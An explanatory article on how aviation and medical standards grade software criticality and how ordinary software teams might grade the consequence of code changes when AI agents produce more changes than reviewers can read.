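# Estimating the consequence of code changes in software that has no hazard analysis

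## How aviation and medicine derive criticality, and what ordinary software lacks

Estimating the consequence of a code change means judging how much harm the change would do if it were wrong. Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have made a similar judgement for decades, though about whole pieces of software rather than single changes. They begin with a *hazard analysis*, a systematic study of how a whole system can cause harm. From it they derive a *criticality level* for each piece of software, based on the worst harm its failure can contribute to. The level determines how much design work, testing and review the software gets.

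Most software has no hazard analysis. In a web shop or a payroll system, a developer proposes a *change*, meaning one modification to the codebase (also called a pull request, merge request or diff), and a colleague reads it before it goes live. This works tolerably while people write changes about as fast as other people can read them. But *agents*, AI systems that write and submit changes with little or no human help on each step, can propose more than the staff can read closely. Somebody then has to choose which changes to read closely, and an obvious basis for the choice is what each change could break. Aviation and medicine have a settled way of judging this for software, but it depends on things that a web shop mostly doesn't have.

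### Aviation: from failure condition to software level

Aircraft makers follow ARP4761, a guideline from the engineering standards body SAE International. The current version, revision A, is *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), which replaced the 1996 original. According to a vendor's guide, Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, the revision split the old hazard assessment into one for the whole aircraft and one for each system. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts the method, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) contains the same steps and is freely available.

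In a functional hazard assessment, analysts start with the functions that the aircraft and its systems are supposed to perform. For each function, they ask what happens if it stops or does the wrong thing, and each answer becomes a *failure condition*. At the level of the whole aircraft, they can do this before knowing how engineers will build the function. They then work out how each failure condition affects the aircraft, its crew, its passengers and anyone nearby. They account for whatever reduces the effect, such as another system that does the same job or a crew that notices in time, and whatever worsens it, such as bad weather or a long diversion. Finally, they grade the severity of the effect on a five-level scale.

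The grade limits how often the failure condition may occur per flight hour, on average, and determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software behind the function.

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
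| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

Engineers assign the levels using a companion guideline, SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). They then meet the objectives for each level in DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Regulators recognised DO-178C in 2013 (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate ‘78*).

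If an autopilot disconnects in cruise with a loud warning, the pilots fly by hand, and analysts might well classify the failure as minor. If it pushes the nose down close to the ground without warning, the pilots may have no time to recover. FAA guidance normally classifies a condition that prevents continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic. The nose-down condition must therefore be extremely improbable, no single failure may cause it, and software that could cause it gets level A unless the designers add independent protection against it. The International Federation of Airworthiness lists autopilots and flight controls as level A, braking systems as B and flight management systems as C. Such lists are shorthand, since the level comes from the assessment of a particular aircraft.

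The FAA points out in its guidance that the law requires some systems, such as public address, whose failures may never be worse than minor, while autopilots, which it does not require, can have catastrophic failures. Whether the law requires a system therefore does not determine its criticality. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that the safety assessment comes before DO-178C applies, so nobody works out the level by reading the code either.

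### Medicine: from harm to software class

Makers of medical devices use two standards. ISO 14971 governs risk management for the whole device, and IEC 62304 governs the life cycle of its software. The first edition of IEC 62304, from 2006, is still in force, as amended by IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). The amendment cites the 2007 edition of ISO 14971, which ISO replaced in 2019. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, reported an official forecast of October 2028 for the second edition of IEC 62304, but thought 2029 might be more realistic. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a draft that replaces the current three classes with two levels by merging B and C.

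Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer first writes down what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then identifies hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and traces the sequences of events that lead to a *hazardous situation*, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. For each situation, it estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The manufacturer assigns the software its class under IEC 62304 only after these steps.

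An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, shows how the classes work. Suppose that the software controlling the rate fails and the pump delivers ten times the intended dose of morphine. The drug is the hazard, the overdose is the hazardous situation, and the harm is that the patient stops breathing. In the decision tree that LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing* reproduces, software starts in class C by default and the manufacturer has to argue it down. What counts in that argument is anything outside the software that controls the risk:

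- The software is class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the risk is acceptable once the outside controls have done their work.
- It is class B if the risk is still unacceptable but the possible harm falls short of serious injury.
- It is class C if the risk is still unacceptable and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

The pump's software is class C if nothing outside it would stop an overdose. If the manufacturer adds a separate device that measures the flow and clamps the line when it runs too fast, and the remaining risk is acceptable, the same software drops to class A without any change to its code. LDRA notes that before 2015, only hardware measures could lower a class in this way. The 2015 amendment also allows an independent software system or a hospital procedure.

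The class then determines what work the IEC amendment requires. Every class needs tests of the complete software system, classes B and C also need a process for verifying individual units, and only class C needs a documented detailed design for each unit. If a manufacturer applies the standard to a group of components together, the highest class in the group applies to all of them unless the manufacturer records a reason for using a lower class.

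### Why both grade software by severity

Aviation and medicine both derive criticality by starting from harm and working down to the component. Both also largely set aside the probability that software will fail, although risk ordinarily combines how bad an outcome is with how probable it is.

Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and it fails every time the same inputs and conditions recur. It doesn't wear out at a rate that engineers can measure on other copies, as a metal bracket does. DASA's *Aviation Software*, guidance from Australia's defence aviation regulator, concludes that engineers can clearly identify the consequences of software failures but cannot express software risks as likelihoods. They therefore match the rigour of development to the worst credible failure condition.

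Testing is not a practical way to show that a program meets the catastrophic limit of one failure in a billion hours. A program that failed at exactly that rate would run on a single machine for an average of about 114,000 years before its first failure. Testers could run many copies at once, but they would still have to show that their inputs matched those of real flights. The FAA regards exhaustive testing of complex systems as impossible or impractical, because nobody can determine all the states or run the number of tests required. It instead bases the rigour of development on the severity of a failure's potential effects.

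The medical standard is more explicit. It contains the sentence "The probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1", which the Johner Institute complains that manufacturers misread. The assumption applies only when the manufacturer determines the safety class, and it does not mean that medical software always fails. It prevents manufacturers from arguing that software deserves a low class because it rarely fails.

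The medical scheme does still consider the probability that a failure causes harm. Class A depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and risk includes that probability. The manufacturer must assume that the pump software fails, but it may still argue that the failure will rarely injure anyone because of the clamp on the line. So "graded by severity" is exactly true of the division between B and C, but only roughly true of the division between A and the other two classes. The Johner Institute finds the wording of the draft second edition muddled on this point.

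There is less evidence than one might expect that this grading produces safety in proportion to the effort. *Software Safety Arguments*, which proposes a different kind of evidence, cites earlier findings that software from a prescribed process may not always reach the assurance its level requires. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway grant that aviation software has a good safety record, but write that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. The derivation of criticality is better supported than the claim that a given amount of rigour produces a given amount of safety, and it is also more useful for deciding where to direct limited attention.

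### Consequence belongs to the use of code

The pump with the clamp suggests that a criticality class depends on both the software and its setting. This is even clearer for general-purpose code.

A small open-source library might have a function that rounds decimal numbers, and rounds up when a number lies exactly halfway between two candidates. An agent proposes a one-line change to round these halfway cases to the nearest even digit instead, a common convention in statistics. How bad would it be if this change were wrong?

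Consider an invented online shop that uses the library twice. Its recommendations service rounds the average star rating of each product to one decimal place, so a product rated 4.25 would drop from 4.3 to 4.2, and probably nobody would notice. Its payments service rounds tax to the nearest cent. A tax of exactly 2.5 cents on an order line would become 2 cents instead of 3, and the shop would start sending out invoices that disagree with its own accounts. Now suppose that a manufacturer uses the same library in an infusion pump, where a nurse enters 0.25 millilitres an hour and the software rounds the rate to one decimal place. The old version delivers 0.3 and the new one 0.2, a third less of a drug that may be keeping a newborn's blood pressure up. (A well-designed pump would not round there at all, but the author of the library has no say in that.)

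The line of code is identical in all three places. Someone reading it in the library's own repository can tell whether it rounds as described, but not how serious a mistake would be, because that depends on callers they have never seen.

Aviation practice treats code the same way. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) covers the reuse of software that the agency approved under older standards. Before reusing such software, even without modification, an applicant must compare the level it was developed to with the level the new installation requires. Software developed to Level 2 under one older version of the standard is acceptable where the new aircraft requires level B, C or D, but for level A the applicant has to upgrade the development evidence. The required level depends on the harm the software could contribute to in the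 new aircraft, even if the code is unchanged.

The consequence of a code change depends on how the code is used, and the text of the change is evidence of that use, sometimes strong evidence. A file called `refund.py` in a folder called `payments` probably moves money, and a command that deletes a customer table would be dangerous in most systems. A reader or language model that guesses consequence from such signs will often be right, because a programmer recorded the use in the name or because the use is nearly always the same. The signs are least reliable for code named after an operation, such as rounding, parsing dates or retrying a failed request, and many services tend to share such code. Names can also make code seem more consequential than it is, since `payments` may hold an abandoned prototype that no customer touches.

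### What ordinary software is missing

If consequence comes from use, an online shop could in principle list its functions and grade their failures, as aircraft makers do. But the shop lacks the conditions under which the list would be complete and other people would accept the grades.

An aircraft is a bounded system, so its manufacturer knows which systems are aboard and can examine each function against the others. This matters because, as the FAA warns, failures that are each minor or major alone may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. The shop's software has no clear boundary, since it calls a card processor, a delivery company's servers and hundreds of open-source libraries, and other companies' programs call it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Functional Safety Analysis* warns that the analysis is only as good as the description of the system's functions, and that the list of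 hazards may be incomplete if the description omits the less obvious ones. In a shop that has grown for ten years, those functions are often undocumented. Even a good description would soon be out of date because the shop changes its software so often.

Certified systems also have a known use. Aircraft fly within approved operating conditions, and a device maker states an intended use before it begins its analysis. The use of ordinary software can change without the developers knowing. For example, a customer service team may start using the shop's order export as its only record of complaints. An export failure that was once a nuisance would then destroy the record of a legal dispute, even though the code had not changed.

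The five aviation classes are based on loss of safety margin, injury and death, effects that everybody in the field agrees to count. The shop can lose sales, charge people wrongly, leak home addresses or send a parcel to a violent former partner, and no regulation ranks these harms against each other. The aviation scale would not help much, because nearly everything the shop does would fall under "no safety effect". SAE International's guideline also leaves out security threats, so a leak of the entire customer database would have no obvious place on the scale. A team without a hazard analysis therefore has to choose its own scale of loss.

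Finally, somebody has to accept the result. An aircraft maker proposes a classification and the FAA decides whether the aircraft complies, though the agency strongly suggests that the two discuss it early. In medicine, the manufacturer's own management sets the policy on which risks are acceptable, and an outside body may then examine how the manufacturer applied it. In an ordinary software shop, the team that wants to release a feature is usually the team that says how much harm it could do, and even an honest team has a reason to grade low. The medical arrangement suggests that part of this gap is easy to close, because a shop's management can set a policy on loss without waiting for a regulator, although the shop would still lack an outside examiner.

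### Separating consequence from likelihood

Without a hazard analysis, the shop has to base its estimate on what it can observe. The *consequence* of a change is how bad the outcome is if the change is wrong, regardless of how likely that is. Its *likelihood* is the chance that the change is wrong and causes an incident.

Several other terms describe parts of the consequence. The *reach* of a change is the set of components that depend on the modified code, directly or through others. For the shop's rounding change, these are recommendations, payments and the invoicing service, which doesn't call the library but takes its figures from payments. The *blast radius* is wider. It covers the services, data and people that a faulty change can affect, so it also includes the customers who pay the wrong tax and the accounts that no longer add up.

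*Exposure* is the share of users or traffic that the faulty change affects, and how long it affects them. If the shop takes 6,000 orders an hour and gives the new version to 1% of them for one hour, 60 orders go through it. If everyone gets it for eight hours overnight, 48,000 do. *Reversibility* is whether undoing the change also undoes its harm. Restoring the old rounding corrects the star ratings at once, but not the invoices that the shop has already sent.

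People easily confuse consequence with likelihood, because both feel like "risk" and a large, messy change looks alarming on both counts. Two changes to the shop illustrate the difference. In one, an engineer edits a single line in payments that sets whether amounts sent to the bank are in cents or euros. The tests pass, a colleague has checked the bank's documentation, and the line is almost certainly right. If it is wrong, the shop charges customers a hundred times what they owe. In the other, an agent rewrites the layout of the recommendations strip in 2,000 lines with hardly any tests. Something will very probably break, and shoppers will then see a blank space under the product.

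Multiplying probability by cost gives an expected loss, which is a sensible figure for many purposes. But suppose the payments change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing €5 million and the recommendations change has an even chance of costing €1,000. Both have an expected loss of €500, even though the shop could absorb a €1,000 loss every week and might not survive a €5 million one. An expected loss is also only as reliable as its least reliable input, and aviation regulators decline to rely on figures like 1 in 10,000 for a particular line of code.

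## Why certification-style review cannot keep pace with continuous deployment

A safety assessment sets the level for software as it stands on that day. Aviation and medicine both have procedures for working out whether the level, the tests and the approval still hold after engineers change the software. These procedures suit products that get new software at long intervals. A team that practises *continuous deployment*, which means giving each change to users as soon as it passes its checks, may release several times in one morning.

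### What a change to certified software sets off

Suppose engineers want to change one constant in an autopilot so that it holds altitude more smoothly. Under DO-178C and the FAA's guidance on changed software, they start with a *change impact analysis* to find what else the new constant could affect. They trace the constant to the requirements it helps to meet, the code that reads it and the tests that exercise it. They check how data and control pass between components, and whether the program still finishes its calculations in time and fits in memory. They also revisit the safety assessment, because a change that gives a component a new way to contribute to a dangerous failure can raise that component's software level.

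The analysis determines how much verification the engineers must repeat. They may have to re-verify any other components that use the altitude signal, even though nobody edited them. The engineers then update the evidence, including the trace tables, the test results and the record of which files make up the release.

Approval is the last step, and US regulations treat minor and major design changes differently. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and major otherwise. A manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method the FAA has accepted, without first sending the agency the supporting data, but a major change needs the FAA's approval.

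IEC 62304 requires similar steps from device makers. If the maker of the infusion pump wants to change how the software rounds the flow rate, someone must approve the request before a programmer acts on it. The maker then checks whether the change adds a new cause of a hazardous situation or interferes with an existing safeguard, such as the clamp on the line. It identifies which earlier work it must repeat, possibly including the safety classification, and reruns any verification the change has invalidated. It also keeps a record linking the request, the approval and the result.

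The regulator may then review the device again. In the United States, a maker whose device was cleared through the common 510(k) route must make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on such submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers.

The effort required depends on the change. A correction inside a well-isolated component needs a short analysis and a few repeated tests. Makers also save effort by collecting many changes into one release, so that they retest and update the evidence only once, but they lose that saving when they deploy continuously.

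### The arithmetic of reading every change

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveys technology workers about how their teams release software. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), the best-performing fifth of teams deployed on demand, several times a day, while the lowest-performing group deployed between once a month and once every six months. According to RDEL's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, only 16.2% of respondents to the 2025 survey reported deploying several times a day. Most teams deploy less often, but a monthly release can still contain thousands of changes, and under a policy of reviewing everything, somebody has to read each one.

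If a company produces 25,000 changes a day and each takes 30 minutes to review (an assumption), review takes 12,500 hours a day. That would need about 1,560 reviewers working eight-hour days and doing nothing else. At ten minutes per change, it would still need about 520 reviewers.

A few companies operate at this scale. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), a paper about a reviewing tool at Google, reports that the company reviews tens of thousands of changes a day, which takes thousands of developer-years per year. This includes the time authors spend answering comments and fixing what reviewers find. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites a Google figure of about 60 minutes of such work per change. Adding that hour to the assumed half hour brings the total for 25,000 changes to about 4,700 full-time people, which is consistent with Google's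 figure of thousands of developer-years.

Google could sustain this because tens of thousands of developers both wrote and reviewed changes. When people write the changes, every new author is also a new reviewer, but agents write changes without adding reviewers.

Suppose the online shop has 20 developers who together write 40 changes a day. At 30 minutes per change, review takes 20 hours a day, or one hour per developer. If agents raise the total to 200 changes a day, review takes 100 hours, or five hours per developer, and the developers still have to instruct the agents and run the shop.

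That covers only the time spent reading. If impact analysis, repeated tests and updated evidence took even two person-days per change, 200 changes a day would occupy 400 people full time.

Larger companies are under the same pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes review at Meta as the volume of changes rises rapidly. Some of the extra code also seems to be held up before it reaches users. Bhati reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which autonomous agents raised the number of commits (saved code changes) by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Review, testing or integration could be causing the delay, and the two percentages alone can't show which.

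### Grades that go out of date

Suppose that the shop somehow found the staff to assess every component once. The assessment would start to age immediately.

The shop might grade its recommendations service as nearly harmless, since a fault leaves a blank space under a product. Months later, the checkout team starts selling "frequently bought together" bundles and reads each bundle's discount from that service. A fault in the service can now change what customers pay, even though its code is the same. The change that made such a fault more serious is in the checkout team's repository, where a reviewer has little reason to think about another service's grade. An aircraft maker that connected a new system to an old one would have to revisit the safety assessment before the aircraft flew.

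New components also appear faster than a slow assessment can cover them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that went from about 500 code repositories to more than 1,000 between 2024 and 2026, a net gain of roughly four a week. If the company had classified every repository at the start of 2024, about half of its repositories would have been unclassified two years later.

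Some of the relevant changes happen outside the company. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), studied how banks, insurers and other financial firms change their systems, and its *Implementing technology change* (2021) reports that most of the firms did not track changes made by their suppliers. Third parties were the root cause of 18% of the incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2019, and 22% of those came from a change at the third party. About 4% of reported incidents therefore began with another company's change, which the affected firm would usually have had no chance to review.

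### What approval boards add

Many companies already have a process that resembles certification, in which a *change advisory board*, usually managers and specialists from outside the team, considers significant changes before they go live. If these boards reliably stopped bad changes, there would be a case for expanding them despite the delay.

In 2019, DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people and asked whether significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. Respondents with such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low-performing group for software delivery. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was linked to a lower *change fail rate*, the share of releases that degrade the service and need fixing.

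The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against review boards than it looks, because DORA groups teams by four measures, and two of them are how often a team deploys and how long a change takes to reach production. A team that waits for a board will do worse on both almost by definition. The fail rate is a fairer test because the board exists to reduce failures. But the survey relies on what people say about their own organisations, and not finding an effect is weaker evidence than finding that there is none.

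Some of the low performers may have approval boards because their releases kept failing. DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish this from boards making releases worse.

DORA hypothesizes that more approvals slow the process down, so teams release larger batches less often, and a large batch does more damage when it goes wrong. Its data supported this. If the hypothesis is right, it is also a reason not to copy the batched releases of certified products. Another survey, Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), associates effective change management with automation and much less manual approval, although both companies sold automation tools.

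The FCA's evidence is better in one respect, because it includes records of actual changes and incidents. The regulator collected figures from 23 firms on over a million changes made in 2019. Overall, 1.6% of changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 changes that firms classed as major. Major changes usually needed a board's approval. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year.

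The higher failure rate doesn't show that boards are useless. Firms class changes as major because they are risky, and participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity. The rate might have been even higher without a board. The approval rate is also weaker evidence against boards than it seems. About 96% of the major changes that firms deployed caused no incident, so a board with perfect foresight would have approved nearly all of them too. Boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend, unless teams had already withdrawn or repaired their weak proposals.

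Limited capacity may be part of the explanation. If 68,000 major changes were spread evenly over 23 firms, each firm would have about 3,000, or twelve every working day. A board that reviewed them all in eight-hour days would have 40 minutes for each.

Firms rush emergency changes through with some of the usual checks shortened, so these changes offer a rough comparison. 1.5% of them led to a new incident, a slightly lower rate than for changes in general. The FCA warns that an incident is often already open when a firm makes an emergency change, so firms may not have logged a second one.

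Other findings in the same review favour formal governance. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents from change than firms with newer ones. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, the fast and automated style that DORA's research generally supports, had a slightly higher failure rate, although the FCA thought the sample too small to be conclusive. Yet firms that made smaller, more frequent releases did better. Together, DORA and the FCA establish only that outside approval clearly slows changes and has not been shown to reduce failures. Broader governance, such as stable rules that people have learned to follow, may well help.

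### What one company did when changes outran reviewers

Review boards deal mainly with significant changes. Ordinary review by a colleague takes less effort and covers far more changes. He et al. studied a company where the introduction of coding agents affected this kind of review.

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged per person within a year. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labeling about 90% of changes as written by AI. The volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

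| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human reviews more than doubled, but the number of changes roughly tripled. For every 100 changes before, about 89 got a human review and 11 did not. By the end, those 100 had become about 310, of which roughly 210 got a human review and 100 did not, so the number of changes that no colleague had looked at grew about ninefold. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments a month throughout.

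He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, controlling for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The decline in human review seems to have come from the number of changes rather than from reviewers skipping the AI-written ones. Late in the period, the company also began to let some changes through on automated approval.

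Quality did not drop suddenly afterwards. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that much of the lost review had not been catching serious faults. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and harm to maintainability. A rare and expensive failure could barely change them, and such failures are the reason to care about consequence. The review figures also cover only one company over time, with no comparison company that kept its old process.

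The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over 50% of merged agent-written changes had no human review in mid-2025, but that by early 2026 this share had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for changes written by people. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and found that the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI than for those without. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. However, human comments per thousand lines of code declined for both kinds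 of change, which could mean that reviewers were reading less closely.

Teams that are short of reviewers therefore don't all respond the same way. Some open-source projects seem to have made review stricter after an early period of merging agents' work unread. The company with a target of doubling its output let review coverage fall, and the coverage figure doesn't show whether the third of changes that people stopped reading were the ones that mattered least.

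### Approving kinds of change in advance

Regulated fields have also found faster ways to approve changes, which suggests that certification need not be hopelessly slow. Under a 2022 US law, a medical device maker can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan contains the modifications the maker expects to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release those modifications without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed method and the device keeps its intended use.

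The maker of software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, for example, may know that it will want to retrain the model on images from new scanners. The plan might allow this whenever the retrained model still finds a stated share of strokes in a fixed set of test images that the developers may not train on. A version that meets this condition can go to hospitals without waiting for the FDA. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use and would need a new authorisation.

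Under the plan, the maker no longer has to wait for the regulator but still has to test and keep records. The plan also requires the maker to say beforehand what it will change and what a good result looks like. Retraining fits well because it is repetitive and has a measurable outcome. Many of a shop's changes are less predictable, but some would fit, such as correcting product descriptions or adding a translation. The shop's managers could agree conditions for these once and then allow every later change that meets them.

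Advice for ordinary software has moved in the same direction. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because it keeps people from focusing on the changes that need attention. It recommends peer review supported by automated tests, with early analysis to flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. He et al. likewise advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

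In all these approaches, people make the slow judgement ahead of time about a class of changes, then apply it quickly to each change as it arrives. Certification already works partly like this. Each component has a software level, and a change to the component inherits that level unless the impact analysis gives a reason to revise it.

The shop can do the same without a regulator. Suppose it has 40 services, and four people spend two hours on each, grading it by the worst it could do. That takes 320 hours of staff time, about as much as three days of reading all 200 daily changes. A script can then look up the grade of the service being changed in less than a second. The one-line edit to the currency units in payments gets close attention because payments has a high grade. The 2,000-line rewrite of the recommendations strip gets less, but that service would need a higher grade if checkout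 started taking discounts from it.

Because of that exception, the grades need a review date and a list of events that trigger an earlier review, such as a new service starting to call an old one or a service starting to store personal data. A program can detect many of these events, so people need to reconsider a grade only when there is a reason to. The lookup also works only if the modified code belongs to a service with a grade. The rounding library is not a service, so it can only take its grade from the services that use it.

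## Setting a scale of loss for services

Before anyone can grade the shop's services, its managers have to decide what counts as a loss and who judges how bad it is. None of the scales published by other organisations fits a shop well, but most contain a rule worth adopting.

Seven of the shop's 40 services are enough to test them on. The storefront shows products and prices, and search helps people find them. Checkout adds up the basket and passes the order on. Payments charges the card. Accounts holds names, addresses and passwords. Email sends order confirmations and newsletters, and an internal dashboard shows staff the previous day's sales totals.

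A useful scale should also distinguish between two very different faults. In the first, the storefront goes down for an hour. At 6,000 orders an hour and €50 an order, the shop misses at most €300,000 in sales, and some of those customers will come back later. In the second, every service stays up, but the payments service charges a hundred times the right amount for ten minutes. If the customers' banks let the charges through, it overcharges 1,000 customers by almost €5 million in total.

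### Borrowing an existing scale

US federal agencies grade their systems with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually known as FIPS 199. For each type of information in a system, the agency rates the harm from three kinds of loss as low, moderate or high: the wrong person sees the information (confidentiality), someone alters or destroys it when they shouldn't (integrity), or people can't get at it when they need it (availability). Low means a limited effect, such as a minor financial loss. Moderate means a serious effect, which can include significant harm to people short of life-threatening injury. High covers deaths, major financial loss and cases where an organisation can no longer perform one of its main functions.

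The system then gets the highest rating of any information it holds under each heading, a rule called the *high water mark*. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor data and routine office records. The sensor data rates high for integrity and availability, so the whole system does too, even though the office records rate lower. The managers also raise the system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate, because a leak about the control system itself would be worse than a leak of anything stored in it.

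This is cheap to do. A shop with ten types of information would have thirty judgements to make, and a companion guide, NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), helps agencies match their information to the categories. (That version is a working draft, which proposes to deal better with privacy.)

But FIPS 199 is about breaches of security. It defines a loss of integrity as *unauthorized* modification or destruction, and the shop's own engineers released the change that caused the hundredfold overcharge. The shop could widen the question to include mistakes. A harder problem is that FIPS 199 rates information but not what programs do with it. NIST acknowledges this in a footnote and assumes, for simplicity, that the information gives a suitable worst case for the whole system. That assumption fails for a service that reorders stock. The service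 holds product codes and shelf counts, which are hardly sensitive, but it could order 10,000 refrigerators even with every count correct.

A *business impact analysis* starts from the organisation's work and identifies what happens when a system stops. An application's tier depends largely on how long it can be down and how much data can be lost, two criteria given in Virtana's *Application Tiering*, a vendor's documentation. In its example, an application in the top tier can tolerate no downtime or data loss, while one two tiers lower might tolerate eight hours of downtime and the loss of an hour's data. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, uses the results to put each new system in a tier and to help decide what to restore first after a disruption, according to its *Business Impact Analysis*.

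Setting the scale mainly takes up the time of people outside engineering, who may be the only ones who know, for example, that the accountants need the invoices on the last day of the month. The two questions work well for the storefront outage but give the wrong answer for the overcharge, because the payments service was never down and lost no data.

Many companies assign each service directly to a *service tier*. Atlassian's *What are service tiers?* recommends a tier for every service, however small, and reserves Tier 1 for services whose failure would significantly affect customers or the company's bottom line. Esri's *System criticality* describes a widely used version with four tiers, from administrative systems to mission-critical ones. A team can assign a tier in minutes, and software can then act on it, for example by alerting a particular person whenever a Tier 1 service is involved.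 The definition of Tier 1 covers both the overcharge and the storefront outage, so a reviewer can't use the tier to distinguish between them.

NASA has more classes and defines them in more detail. Its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, classify software by how NASA uses it, how critical the system is to major programmes, how much people depend on it, how complex it is and how much the agency has invested. Class A is for human spaceflight, B is for uncrewed spacecraft and large aircraft, C is for mission support, D is for basic engineering and research tools, E is for design concepts and prototypes, and F is for business and office computing. If two classes seem to apply, NASA assigns the higher one.

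NASA's classes are useless to the shop because all 40 of its services would fall into class F, along with NASA's payroll, travel bookings and public website. The letters also don't run strictly in order of consequence. According to NASA, a defect in class F software may affect mission objectives or safety, while one in class E generally won't. But the shop can copy NASA's format of listing examples and exclusions for each class, which prevents many arguments. For example, class A excludes the software in an iPod that an astronaut takes along for personal use, because the mission doesn't need it even though it flies in space.

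NIST's definition of *critical software*, which it wrote in 2021 under a presidential order on cybersecurity, takes a different approach and goes by function and privilege. According to the glossary entry NIST's *critical software*, a program qualifies if at least one of its components has any of these attributes:

- It runs with elevated privileges or manages them.
- It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
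- It controls access to data or to operational technology, meaning machinery and its controls.
- It performs a function critical to trust.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

Software that depends directly on such a component counts too.

An assessor can check much of this definition from permissions and configuration, without interviewing anyone, and it catches software that a business impact analysis could easily miss. For example, the tool that installs new versions on the shop's servers handles no sales, but anyone who controls it can control what runs on those servers. Accounts qualifies because it controls access to customer data. Payments might not qualify if it runs with ordinary permissions and the shop takes "critical to trust" to refer to security. If all 40 services directly use the same login library, the clause on dependencies could make every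 one of them critical. The definition couldn't then rank them, because it only classifies software as critical or not.

### A light hazard analysis

All of these methods grade a service by a general description of it. A fuller alternative is to work out how the service could cause a loss, in a small version of the hazard assessment that regulated fields require. One way to do this is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), part of a framework that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The framework treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when nothing breaks. A person or software component in the system takes an action that is wrong in the circumstances, often based on an incorrect model of them.

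To analyze a single function, such as the shop's refunds, the analysts first list the *losses*, the outcomes that the shop will not accept. These could include customers losing money and the shop paying out money it doesn't owe. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), a set of slides from Google, advises keeping causes out of this list.

The next step in STPA is to identify the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For refunds, one hazard is that the shop's records of who has been refunded don't match the card processor's. The mismatch could last for days before anyone lost money, and someone could correct it in that time.

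The analysts then draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Payments is a controller. Its control action is sending a refund, and its feedback is the card processor's confirmation. A customer service clerk sits above payments in the diagram, approves returns, and sees a status on a screen. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical structure for a Google system has only 10 to 15 boxes, because it keeps the lines of control and leaves out most of the traffic between programs.

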